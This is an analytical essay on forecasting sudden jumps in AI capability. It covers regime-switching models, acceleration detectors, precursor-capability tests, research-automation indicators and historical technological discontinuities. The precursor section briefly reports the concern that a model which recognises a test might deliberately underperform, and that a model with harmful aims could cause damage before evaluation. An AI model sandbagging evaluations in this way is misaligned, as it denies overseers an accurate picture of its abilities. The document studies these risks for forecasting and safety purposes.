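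*A new financial stability risk index* (Deghi, Welz and Żochowski, 2018) divides systemic risk into a build-up phase, in which debts and asset prices rise over several years, and a phase in which a shock spreads through the financial system. The trigger is unpredictable, so even with good data, a build-up indicator may not show when a crisis will start, though it can show that one is likely. The paper's index adds measures of how shocks spread between banks, and it predicts large falls in output only one quarter ahead. It rose at the outbreak of the subprime crisis in 2007 and peaked in late 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. By then it was more useful for judging how bad the recession would be than for preventing the crisis.

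AI indicators divide the same way. Measures of research automation and tests for precursor capabilities are meant to show a build-up, while acceleration detectors respond to a change that has already begun.

### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested an acceleration detector on simulated data, in which they knew when progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, 600 AI models appeared over ten years. Their capability rose in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, with some random noise. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each model had scores on a random quarter of them, and the simulation dropped any score below 5% or above 95%.

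The detector used only the remaining scores. It estimated every model's capability with the method behind the ECI, then fitted a line with one bend to the most capable models, placing the bend at the date that gave the best fit. If the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it, the detector reported an acceleration.

In the main example, the acceleration was detected about three months after it began. The delay was usually two to three months when noise was moderate and every new model followed the faster trend. Detection was 27% faster on average when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

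Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. A rough calculation gives almost the same answer. If readings arrive at a steady rate, the error in a fitted slope is proportional to:

noise ÷ (length of the period)^1.5

With eight times the noise, keeping the error constant therefore takes 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, so a monitoring programme could gain a lot from more consistent testing, such as running every model with the same harness.

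Ho and colleagues also tried fourfold and eightfold accelerations, but surprisingly, the detector was hardly any faster at detecting them. This may be because the simulated benchmarks did not get harder at a faster rate, so rapidly improving models would soon have scored above 95% on many of them, and those scores were dropped. METR's difficulty measuring horizons above 16 hours suggests that real detectors could face the same problem.

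A delay in detecting an acceleration matters more when the acceleration is larger. If the rate of progress doubles, three months of undetected acceleration put progress three months ahead of the old schedule. If the rate rises eightfold, the same three months bring two years of ordinary progress, which puts it 21 months ahead. Some delay is unavoidable because the detector needs readings from after the change to estimate the new slope. It can therefore help people respond to an acceleration but can't warn them before one starts. The delay would be longer for anyone relying on public scores if a developer used its best models internally before releasing them.

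Ho and colleagues then ran simulations with no acceleration. The detector still reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably partly because the method searches for the date where a change in slope fits best, and a few readings that are high by chance near the end of a series can look like a steeper slope. Requiring a larger change in slope would reduce false alarms but miss smaller accelerations. In the real data, the change in slope was just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used, so the detector would have reported an acceleration if the threshold had been slightly lower.

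They call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations worth investigating, which seems right. The exact percentages also deserve less weight than the general pattern, because the settings in the paper's appendix differ somewhat from those in its main text.

Simulated scores also leave out some of the ways real scores can mislead. For example, developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with ones they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. But that is about two and a half months of progress, or nearly as much as a doubled rate would add in three months. If developers suddenly began to tune their models more heavily, the scores could look like the start of an acceleration.

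### Precursor capabilities

Developers also look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model that can find simple security flaws might come before one that can break into a well-defended network. If tests find no precursor, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat more capable model. If they find one, the developer should have time to add safeguards before the dangerous ability arrives. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly discussed this gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, sometimes called a safety buffer, and OpenAI's framework implicitly depended on it.

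In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers have little reason to expect the gap to be large enough. Their simplest worry is that developers may test too infrequently. Suppose a precursor appears at 160 on the invented index from the introduction, the dangerous ability appears at 170, and the developer tests its models every six months. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, and the developer loses six months of warning.

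| Path from year 5 | Time between precursor and dangerous ability | Warning in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 12 months | 6 months |
| Rate doubles | 6 months | None |
| Jump of 30 points | None | None |

The warning is longest when progress is ordinary and disappears when progress is sudden. More frequent testing would help if the rate doubled, because monthly tests would leave at least five months of warning. It would not help with the jump from 150 to 180, because the index would pass both thresholds at once.

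The two abilities might also arrive together because they have the same cause. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even a better way of drawing out a model's abilities could improve both at once, without new training. Cybersecurity tests offer some support for this. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off in the first test, even though the model already had the ability.

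A test can therefore show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. They worry most about models that pursue harmful aims of their own. If the danger is human misuse, thorough tests between training and release could still catch a sudden gain in time, provided nobody steals the model first. But a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal use, before anyone tests the finished version.

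These are strong reasons not to treat the absence of a precursor as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to give up on precursors as an alarm. Lo Duca and Peltonen's model missed one in six of the quarters before extreme stress, and half its alarms were false, but it was still better than no alarm for a policymaker equally worried about both errors. Whether precursors are similarly useful depends on how often they fail. Barnett and Thiergart argue that precursors can fail but don't estimate how often, and too few dangerous abilities are on record to estimate the rate from past cases.

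Developers could get a partial answer by checking, for harmless abilities in past models, how often success on one-hour tasks came at least one test before success on four-hour tasks. This would measure the usual gap under ordinary progress, but it would reveal much less about the gap after a new training method, when a warning would be most valuable.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

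If AI starts to speed up its own development, the change should appear inside AI companies before it appears in the scores of released models. Sarma and colleagues therefore say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They suggest that anyone who has planned for slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

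The share of research that AI does is not enough to show how much AI speeds research up. Suppose a project has two stages that take equally long, and AI takes over the first, which is half the work. The project goes twice as fast if AI does that stage instantly, but only a third faster if AI does it in half the time.

The speed-up is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it is harder to measure because nobody can observe how quickly the same company would have progressed without AI. Companies can ask their staff, but staff may overestimate the gain, as they probably did when they reported a fourfold gain at Anthropic. A controlled experiment could measure the effect on particular tasks, but faster coding might not speed up a whole research programme as much.

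Sarma and colleagues think the leading companies are best placed to track research automation and should agree on a standard way to do so. They acknowledge that a company might refuse to be the first to report, since the figures could help competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation. They suggest voluntary industry-wide commitments or government-supported agreements to share information. Otherwise, outsiders would have to infer the level of automation from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be far less reliable.

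Self-reported figures may be biased in either direction. A company seeking investment has a reason to exaggerate how productive its AI is at research, while one facing new regulation may prefer to understate it. Even an honest company could create a false jump in the figures by changing what counts as an automated task. An outside auditor could check that the definition had stayed the same without publishing commercial secrets.

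Lead time is perhaps the largest unknown. Economists can look up how long credit booms lasted before past banking crises. AI has no comparable record of how much research automation must rise to affect the growth of capability, or how long the effect takes. Until it does, a figure such as 50% is a reasonable cause for concern, but forecasters can't use it to predict when that growth will change.

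### Several indicators and no automatic tripwires

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect signals together. Their table of indicators for the RAND report covers five areas, each connected to a question forecasters disagree on.

| Area | What to watch | What it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed to resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
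| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI performs, and its contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still improve capability | Whether larger training runs are bringing diminishing returns |
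| Sensitive capabilities | Results of tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

Evidence from finance gives some support for combining indicators. On the data used to fit it, Lo Duca and Peltonen's full model caught slightly more of the quarters before extreme stress than the best single indicator did, and 66% of its alarms were correct, compared with 48% for the single indicator. But the model's weights were based on past crises, while for AI someone would have to choose them by judgement. Some AI indicators might also move together for a reason other than a jump in capability, such as a new model being tuned to popular tests.

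AI benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the best models often reach the top of a leading benchmark's range within two years. Models may also have seen the questions during training. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the test. An AI benchmark may become useless as an indicator before it has provided any warning, whereas Beutel and colleagues could follow credit and house prices for 45 years.

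Sarma and colleagues intend their indicators to structure a continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary. They warn against using the indicators as tripwires for automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

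The same report recommends "explicit triggers for reassessment", one of which is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The two recommendations are compatible if crossing a threshold requires people to review their plans but leaves them free to decide what to do next. Given false-alarm rates like those of Ho and colleagues' detector, a compulsory review is much easier to justify than a compulsory halt to development.

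The ignored milestones may have been poor indicators that deserved to be ignored, but they may also have been ignored because nobody had promised to act on them. An organisation that decides how to respond only after a threshold is crossed can always find a reason why that threshold doesn't matter.

Leaving thresholds open also makes indicators hard to test. An indicator with no threshold and no lead time can never produce a false alarm or miss an event, so nobody can find out whether it works. Forecasters can specify both without committing anyone to a response. For example, they might predict that within 12 months of AI performing half of all research tasks at a leading company, the ECI will be rising at least one and a half times as fast as before. A year after the company reached that level, anyone could check whether the prediction was right.

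## The case for joining the two through regime probabilities

A prediction of that kind connects an indicator to a change of regime, but it doesn't yet change the capability forecast. A third approach adds that step by having the forecaster keep a separate model for each regime and use the indicators to set each model's weight. The overall forecast is the weighted sum from the introduction.

The weights add up to one, so the result is an integrated model, but the forecaster estimates its parts separately. The ordinary model can come from recent trend data, the model of fast progress from past technologies or simulations of AI research, and the weights from indicators. Guesses about jumps then don't affect the estimate of the ordinary trend, and the forecast still gives one probability for each outcome.

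No AI forecaster seems to have published a forecast built in exactly this way. Sarma and colleagues come close. They want people to revise slow-progress assumptions when certain indicators cross a threshold, which in effect shifts weight from one regime to another, although they don't describe it in those terms or say how much weight to shift. Tetlock's view that tournaments and tail methods are complementary is also consistent with this approach.

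### How the weights change

The weights change in two ways. After each new reading of capability, a calculation called a filter updates the probability of each regime. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, writes it as a repeated use of Bayes's law. The filter first carries the old weights forward:

expected weight of regime j = sum over regimes i of (last weight of i) × (chance of moving from i to j)

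It then compares the new reading, y, with what each regime's model predicted:

new weight of j = (expected weight of j) × f_j(y) ÷ (sum over regimes k of (expected weight of k) × f_k(y))

Here f_j(y) is the probability density that regime j's model gave to the reading. In the earlier example, this calculation raised the chance of the fast regime from 10% to 51% after a gain of 22 points. The filter needs only these densities from the models, so the models can be of different kinds. Hamilton notes that the densities don't have to come from the same family, so ordinary progress could have a bell curve and jumps a fat-tailed distribution.

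Filters have done well at recognising recessions. Every quarter since 2005, Hamilton has published the probability that the US economy was in recession, without later revisions, and he reports that these probabilities closely track the official recession dates. But he waits for one more quarter of data before publishing each one. A filter that uses only capability readings also recognises a jump late, as an acceleration detector does.

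The other step lets an indicator raise the chance of a change in advance. The transition probability follows a logistic function, as the crash probability did in Berkowitz's model:

chance of moving from ordinary to fast = σ(a + b × x)

where x is the latest value of the indicator, measured from its average. If a is −2.94, the yearly chance of a change is 5% when the indicator is at its average. If b is 1 per standard deviation, a reading two standard deviations above average raises that chance to 28%. According to EViews' *User’s Guide*, a manual for statistical software, economists were using switching probabilities of this form by 1994. An example from the software company Estima uses last period's growth in a leading indicator in two such equations, one for leaving each regime. The filter works as before, with the new transition probabilities in place of the fixed ones.

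If regimes can end, evidence about the current regime matters less for distant years. Under the earlier transition matrix, a 51% chance that this year is fast implies a 36% chance that the fifth year from now will be fast. If this year is certain to be ordinary, that chance is 28%.

### A stock-market warning system

Engel and colleagues built a warning system for Japanese and European shares by estimating its parts one at a time. They began with the two-regime model described earlier, which has fixed switching probabilities, and used a filter to find the probability that each month was turbulent. They then fitted a second two-regime model to the months with a probability above 50%, dividing them into good and bad ones. Every month therefore had a probability of being green (calm), yellow (turbulent but rising) or red (turbulent and falling), and the three probabilities added up to one.

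Engel and colleagues used economic indicators only after that step. They converted each filtered probability p into log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and used a regression to predict next month's log odds from the indicators available this month. For Japan, they tested 37 economic factors and products of pairs of them. The first regression was heavily overfitted, so they started again with four factors suggested by an earlier American model and added others one by one. The final regression explained 53% of the variation in the log odds of turbulence in Japan and 62% in Europe.

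The predicted probabilities differed from the filtered ones by a large margin, averaging 27 percentage points in both markets. They were still useful in a simulated investment test from August 2004 to September 2014. The strategy put up to a third of the money into each of the Japanese, European and American share indexes. It held less of an index as the chance of red rose, and none if red was the most likely state. The rest of the money went into short-term US government debt.

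| | Constant third in each index | Strategy using the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | 3.85% | 5.58% |
| Yearly volatility | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 55% | 31% |

The test ignored trading costs, although the strategy could change its holdings every month. It also covered only one decade with one enormous crash, so much of the advantage may come from handling that crash well. Engel and colleagues call the predictions out of sample but don't say whether they chose the indicators without using the later data. The case shows that the method can work, at least with decades of monthly returns.

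### From an alarm to a forecast

Suppose the chance of a regime change within the year is 10%, and an alarm sounds in 80% of years with a change and 20% of years without one. In 1,000 such years, 100 have a change, and the alarm sounds in 80 of them. It also sounds in 180 of the other 900. A change therefore occurs in 80 of the 260 years with an alarm, or 31%, and in 20 of the 740 years without an alarm, or 2.7%.

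These weights can go straight into the forecast for the invented index, where the chance of reaching 200 in year 8 was about 2% on the unbroken trend and 84% after a regime change. Ignoring changes in later years, the results are:

| | Chance of a regime change | Expected index in year 8 | Chance of reaching 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm is checked | 10% | 183 | 10% |
| Alarm | 31% | 189 | 27% |
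| Silence | 2.7% | 181 | 4.5% |

When the alarm sounds, the chance of reaching 200 nearly triples, but the expected index rises by only six points. When it stays silent, the chance falls to 4.5%. That is below the 5% threshold from the earlier safeguard example, so a forecaster who would have bought the safeguard before checking the alarm would now decide not to. About half of that 4.5% comes from regime changes that the alarm would miss.

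Once the year's capability reading arrives, the filter can update the chance that the regime has changed. With the ordinary and fast regimes from the earlier filtering example, a 22-point gain in the index raises that chance to 80% if the alarm had sounded and to 20% if it had not.

### Conditional trees

Choosing the indicators is a separate problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's method for finding near-term questions whose answers would most change a long-run estimate. The paper's long-run question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so its trees concern harm, but the method could also be used for jumps in capability.

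The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, named events that would change the estimate, and said by how much. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters gave quick judgements to narrow them down. Superforecasters and 11 experts then examined a smaller set more carefully.

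To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

p is the present estimate of the long-run risk, q is the chance that the near-term event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates if it does and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty and is highest when p is one half. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer to the question should remove. For the invented alarm above, that share is 22%. An unlikely event can still score highly. One superforecaster gave an event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gave the question a score of 25%.

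That event was AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, or other parts of ordinary life by 2030. It ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups. The superforecasters' highest score overall, 6.3%, was for a scenario in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response fails to reduce the risk of a repeat. The experts' highest, 14.7%, was for the question of whether an AI with human-level general abilities and good signs of alignment (having the aims its developers intend) would exist by 2070.

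Superforecasters found the 2030 questions from the interviews nine times as informative on average as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That is encouraging, but the result comes from seven or eight people, and one person's strong opinion produced much of the score for some questions. The experts' results are less encouraging for early warning. The experts expected the 2030 questions to remove only 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070, so the most informative answers might come too late to be of much use.

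These scores also depend on people predicting how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured actual changes instead. It asked eight AI models to write near-term questions about 293 larger ones traded on a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each near-term question was answered. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the other five did no better than the baseline. Informative questions seem hard to find, at least for the AI models tested.

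### Weights without past changes

One objection is that there have been too few regime changes to estimate the weight on an AI indicator. Borrowing a weight from elsewhere is risky. *Identifying indicators of systemic risk* (Hartwig, Meinerding and Schüler, 2020) used indicators to predict financial disruption in the G7 countries, then used the predicted probability to forecast economic growth and its worst 5% of outcomes. A ratio of credit to GDP that was high relative to its trend pointed to higher risk in some countries and lower risk in others. Similarly, heavy spending on computing power might precede a jump in AI capability or indicate that progress is getting more expensive.

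The main reply is to ask people to estimate the weights. For an on-off alarm, they estimate the chance of a change and how often the alarm would sound with and without one. Those answers determine a and b in the logistic formula. In the example, they imply that the odds of a change are 16 times as high when the alarm sounds as when it is silent. Ordinary years provide data on false alarms, so only some of the numbers have to come from judgement.

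The forecaster can then report a range. This table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of a change after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 31% | 2.7% |
| Alarm sounds in 50% of years with a change | 22% | 6.5% |
| Alarm sounds in 95% of years with a change | 35% | 0.7% |
| Prior chance of a change is 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Prior chance of a change is 20% | 50% | 5.9% |

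After an alarm, the chance that the index reaches 200 ranges from 17% to 43%, and the safeguard is worth buying anywhere in that range. After silence, the chance is only 3% to 8%, but that range includes the 5% threshold, so whether to buy the safeguard depends on the assumptions. The share of changes that an alarm catches is especially hard to know, and it matters much more when a forecaster wants to treat silence as reassurance.

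Elicited weights may be poor. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, and many of their forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted each other. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between surveys less than a year apart. Elicitation does at least let more people contribute and compare their assumptions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's model. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts, along with conditional questions linking each one to extinction.

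### Indicators that move together

A forecaster who treats related indicators as independent will count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second alarm has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first. If the two are independent and both sound, the chance of a change is 64%. If the second only copies the first, the chance should stay at 31%, the same as with the first alarm alone. The dependence between indicators can also vary over time. The correlation between Engel and colleagues' probabilities of turbulence for Japan and the United States was 0.29 in the late 1990s but 0.94 during the financial crisis. Alarms may therefore provide the least independent evidence when they all sound together.

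The remedy is to estimate combinations directly. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. Considered separately, the events multiplied the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Simply multiplying these figures together is clearly wrong, because it would raise the risk about 1,400-fold and turn even the group's original 0.25% estimate into 350%. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, their estimate rose 10.7-fold. Overlap between the events can't explain the whole gap, because the two surveys also averaged people's answers differently.

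Estimating each combination of indicators quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 combinations. McCaslin and colleagues considered even 16 too many to ask their experts to estimate. A forecaster with many indicators would do better to group closely related ones and elicit one weight per group.

### When people act on the warning

Successful responses to an alarm can also distort its record. If developers respond to every alarm and prevent half of the regime changes that would have followed, a change comes after 15% of alarms instead of 31%. A forecaster who estimated the weight from that record would greatly underestimate how informative the alarm is. If developers then stopped responding, changes would again follow 31% of alarms.

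Forecasters can avoid this mistake by stating the response they assume. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. In the example, the chance of reaching 200 after an alarm is 27% if nobody responds and about 15% if the response halves the chance of a regime change. Some of McCaslin and colleagues' questions include the response in the event being forecast, as with the million deaths and the ineffective response. Such questions can help predict the final outcome, but they are less useful to someone deciding how to respond, because the answers depend partly on what that person does.

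An indicator's weight also isn't enough to estimate the effect of a response. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so an event that greatly raises the estimated risk may only be a symptom of something else. Preventing that event could remove the warning without reducing the danger.

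## Whether jumps have the same causes as ordinary progress

The choice between one model and two depends partly on whether jumps are large outcomes of the same process that produces ordinary progress or have their own causes, as Sornette's dragon kings do. If they have their own causes, the trend carries little information about them.

### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

The most thorough historical evidence comes from AI Impacts, which looked for jumps in 37 technological trends (38 in its final tables). The group started with inventions that seemed to have brought sudden progress, including some suggested by the public, then looked for measures with usable data. Because it chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, it treats the rates of jumps it found as a loose upper bound. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes ten events that caused clear jumps,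 each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Record that jumped | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Start of a period of much faster growth |
| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | A new technology replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed after about a month |
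| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Planes at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | A busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | A new source of energy |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | An army wanted to frighten a distant city |
| Intercontinental missiles | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Rockets at last had the range |
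| A new superconductor | Temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight of 1919 had ordinary causes. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. Ships therefore held the record for the fastest crossing until planes had the range, and by then planes were about four times as fast. If the first plane had been able to cross at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Intercontinental missiles had a similar history, and AI Impacts says that anyone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

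A model of the record for crossing the Atlantic would have needed a separate term for jumps unless it also included the range and speed of planes. So a jump can have ordinary causes even when the series that jumps doesn't show them.

Nuclear weapons are a better example of a jump with its own cause. They used a recently discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A thousand years of data on chemical explosives contained nothing about fission. The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun were unusual choices more than breakthroughs. The ship ran at a loss, and the gun fired a small payload too inaccurately to hit much smaller than a city. A similar gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. An AI company could cause a jump in the same way, by choosing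 to spend far more on one training run than anyone had before.

Jumps also tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump should raise the probability of a fast regime.

The historical frequency of jumps gives very different forecasts for AI depending on whether it is measured per year or per record. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. Suppose an AI series sets 50 new records in ten years. The yearly rate gives about a 1% chance of at least one large jump, and the rate per record gives about 51%. The yearly rate is probably too low for a field as fast-moving as AI, because many of the historical trends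 ran for centuries with few records. The rate per record may be much too high.

The number of jumps also depends on which curve the forecaster treats as normal. Royal Navy ship sizes have more than a dozen jumps of more than ten years, but none when compared with the hyperbolic curve that shrinks the Great Eastern's jump. Land-speed records have no such jump when compared with one straight line, but four when compared with several shorter lines. AI Impacts measured 88 jumps of at least ten years and judged only 20 of them to be robust. A forecaster whose ordinary model includes acceleration, as the models of AI research do, will therefore see fewer jumps in the same data.

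AI Impacts left open whether small and large steps follow one recognisable distribution, which may be the most useful question for choosing a model. If they do, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a large jump from the many small steps. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, but in AI even a two-year jump would be very large.

### Arguments about human-level AI

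AI could still be more prone to jumps than other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that progress will jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open.

One argument for expecting a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. A second argument is that a developer could copy the first human-level system thousands of times. But people can copy any software, and new software usually replaces something only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump but doesn't create one. A third argument is that AI could improve AI in a feedback loop. Feedback loops are common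 too, and they rarely run fast and far enough to dominate anything. AI Impacts says it would take this argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth, and some of the models of AI research described earlier now do, at least in part of their range.

Most of these replies depend on the claim that jumps are rare. The review relied on about five verified jumps of more than ten years, before the historical study was finished. Katja Grace, who led the study, later found many more and wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

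Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on AI risk, have disagreed for years about whether jumps have the same causes as ordinary progress. Yudkowsky expects a sharp break. A statement of his side's case, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, gives self-improvement as the biggest reason for a break but not the only one. It adds that people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA yet achieve vastly different things. This "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, so that general intelligence would be like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". AI Impacts objects that evolution was not selecting for the things people are unusually good at, such as science, and that much of human success may come from sharing ideas through language.

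Christiano argues from economics that many people will work on anything obviously valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. He thinks there were excellent reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be an exception and that nobody has given comparable reasons for AI. He predicts that AI will improve fairly continuously, not that it will be safe. He expects new methods to start out worse than the old ones, so people can watch them improve before they take the lead.

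In the invented index from the introduction, the old method reaches 150 in year 5 and gains 10 points a year. Suppose a new method stands at 110 that year and gains 30 points a year. The two meet at 170 in year 7, and the index then rises three times as fast, with no jump. But if the new method can't be used until the middle of year 8 because some part is missing, it is at 215 by then and the old method is at 185, so the index jumps by 30 points. The new method improves just as smoothly in both cases, so anyone measuring it separately could see the change coming. The index alone would show no sign of the change beforehand in either case.

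Critics of Christiano reply that people may not pay attention to a technology while it is still crude, just as early cars got little attention until they were good enough to replace horses. One critic accepted that progress over the next year should be fairly predictable but thought an unknown technology could easily appear and mature within ten years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky weren't arguing about how to build a forecast, so we can only infer their positions on that. Christiano's view seems to suit one model that tracks several methods at once. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold, ordinary progress could carry AI past it, but the trend up to that point would be little help in predicting what comes after.

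### Smooth progress relative to inputs

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on an assumption close to Christiano's. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, data and research effort increase. They do not assume that progress will be smooth over time. If AI automates AI research, research effort could increase sharply, and they see a significant chance that capabilities would then jump within a short period.

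Suppose the invented index gains 10 points whenever inputs double, and inputs normally double every year. If automation multiplies inputs by eight in one year, the index gains 30 points. That puts it two years ahead of its usual trend over time, even though each doubling of inputs still adds 10 points. So even if Shah and colleagues are right, someone who forecasts dates still has to allow for a jump in the inputs.

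Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. One is that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard on the thing being measured. Such work divides into many smaller problems. If all of them must be solved, the slowest to be solved limits overall progress, and if solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, which tend to average out. Historical data from AI Impacts give this some support. They show 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.3 per trend in measures of how well products did their main job, though only six trends measured the latter.

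They also claim that general capabilities have not made large, sudden jumps so far. In one study they cite, forecasts of broad benchmark scores for models trained with ten times more compute were off by up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. A third found that something like general competence rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

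They claim that jumps happen on individual tasks, but almost never from chance-level performance to above 90% in one step. They found only a few cases. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, each after training compute had risen about tenfold or more. Finally, they find specific proposals for future jumps unlikely. They take most seriously the idea that models will cross a threshold, for example in how coherently the models reason. But thresholds exist in other fields too, and jumps there are still rare.

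This is good evidence that scaling up a familiar method gives fairly predictable results, but much weaker evidence about new methods. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough shift in approach could change the rate of progress and would force them to rethink their plan. They also note that most studies hold the surrounding software fixed while models grow. If someone outside a company found a much better way to use its released models, many users could gain untested abilities at once.

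Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating trends often works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but not for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could do did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. He expects many more abilities to appear suddenly over the next decade.

He instead estimates how hard a task is from what the human brain needs. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's could take between the amount of computation already used on AI and 10^45 operations. That range spans at least 15 powers of ten, and he treats each as equally likely. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of them, which gives about a 20% chance of success. He halves this to account for doubts about the model, but says the true figure should be significantly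 higher than 10% because people can use their compute more flexibly than evolution did. The numbers are very rough, but the method gives a probability for a jump without using past jumps or the trend.

### Abrupt abilities in language models

Researchers have argued about sudden new abilities in language models since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities are "emergent". They meant that smaller models lack these abilities and larger models have them, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples.

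In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric might create the effect. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and all of them must be correct. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, the whole answer is right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token the score is 3%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. They reported that most of the possible jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved either exact answers like this or multiple choice, and that smoother metrics gave smoother and more predictable trends.

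This reply explains why a score jumps, but it doesn't always help predict the jump. A program with one wrong token may not run, and people usually care whether it runs. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may find the smooth metric only after the jump has happened.

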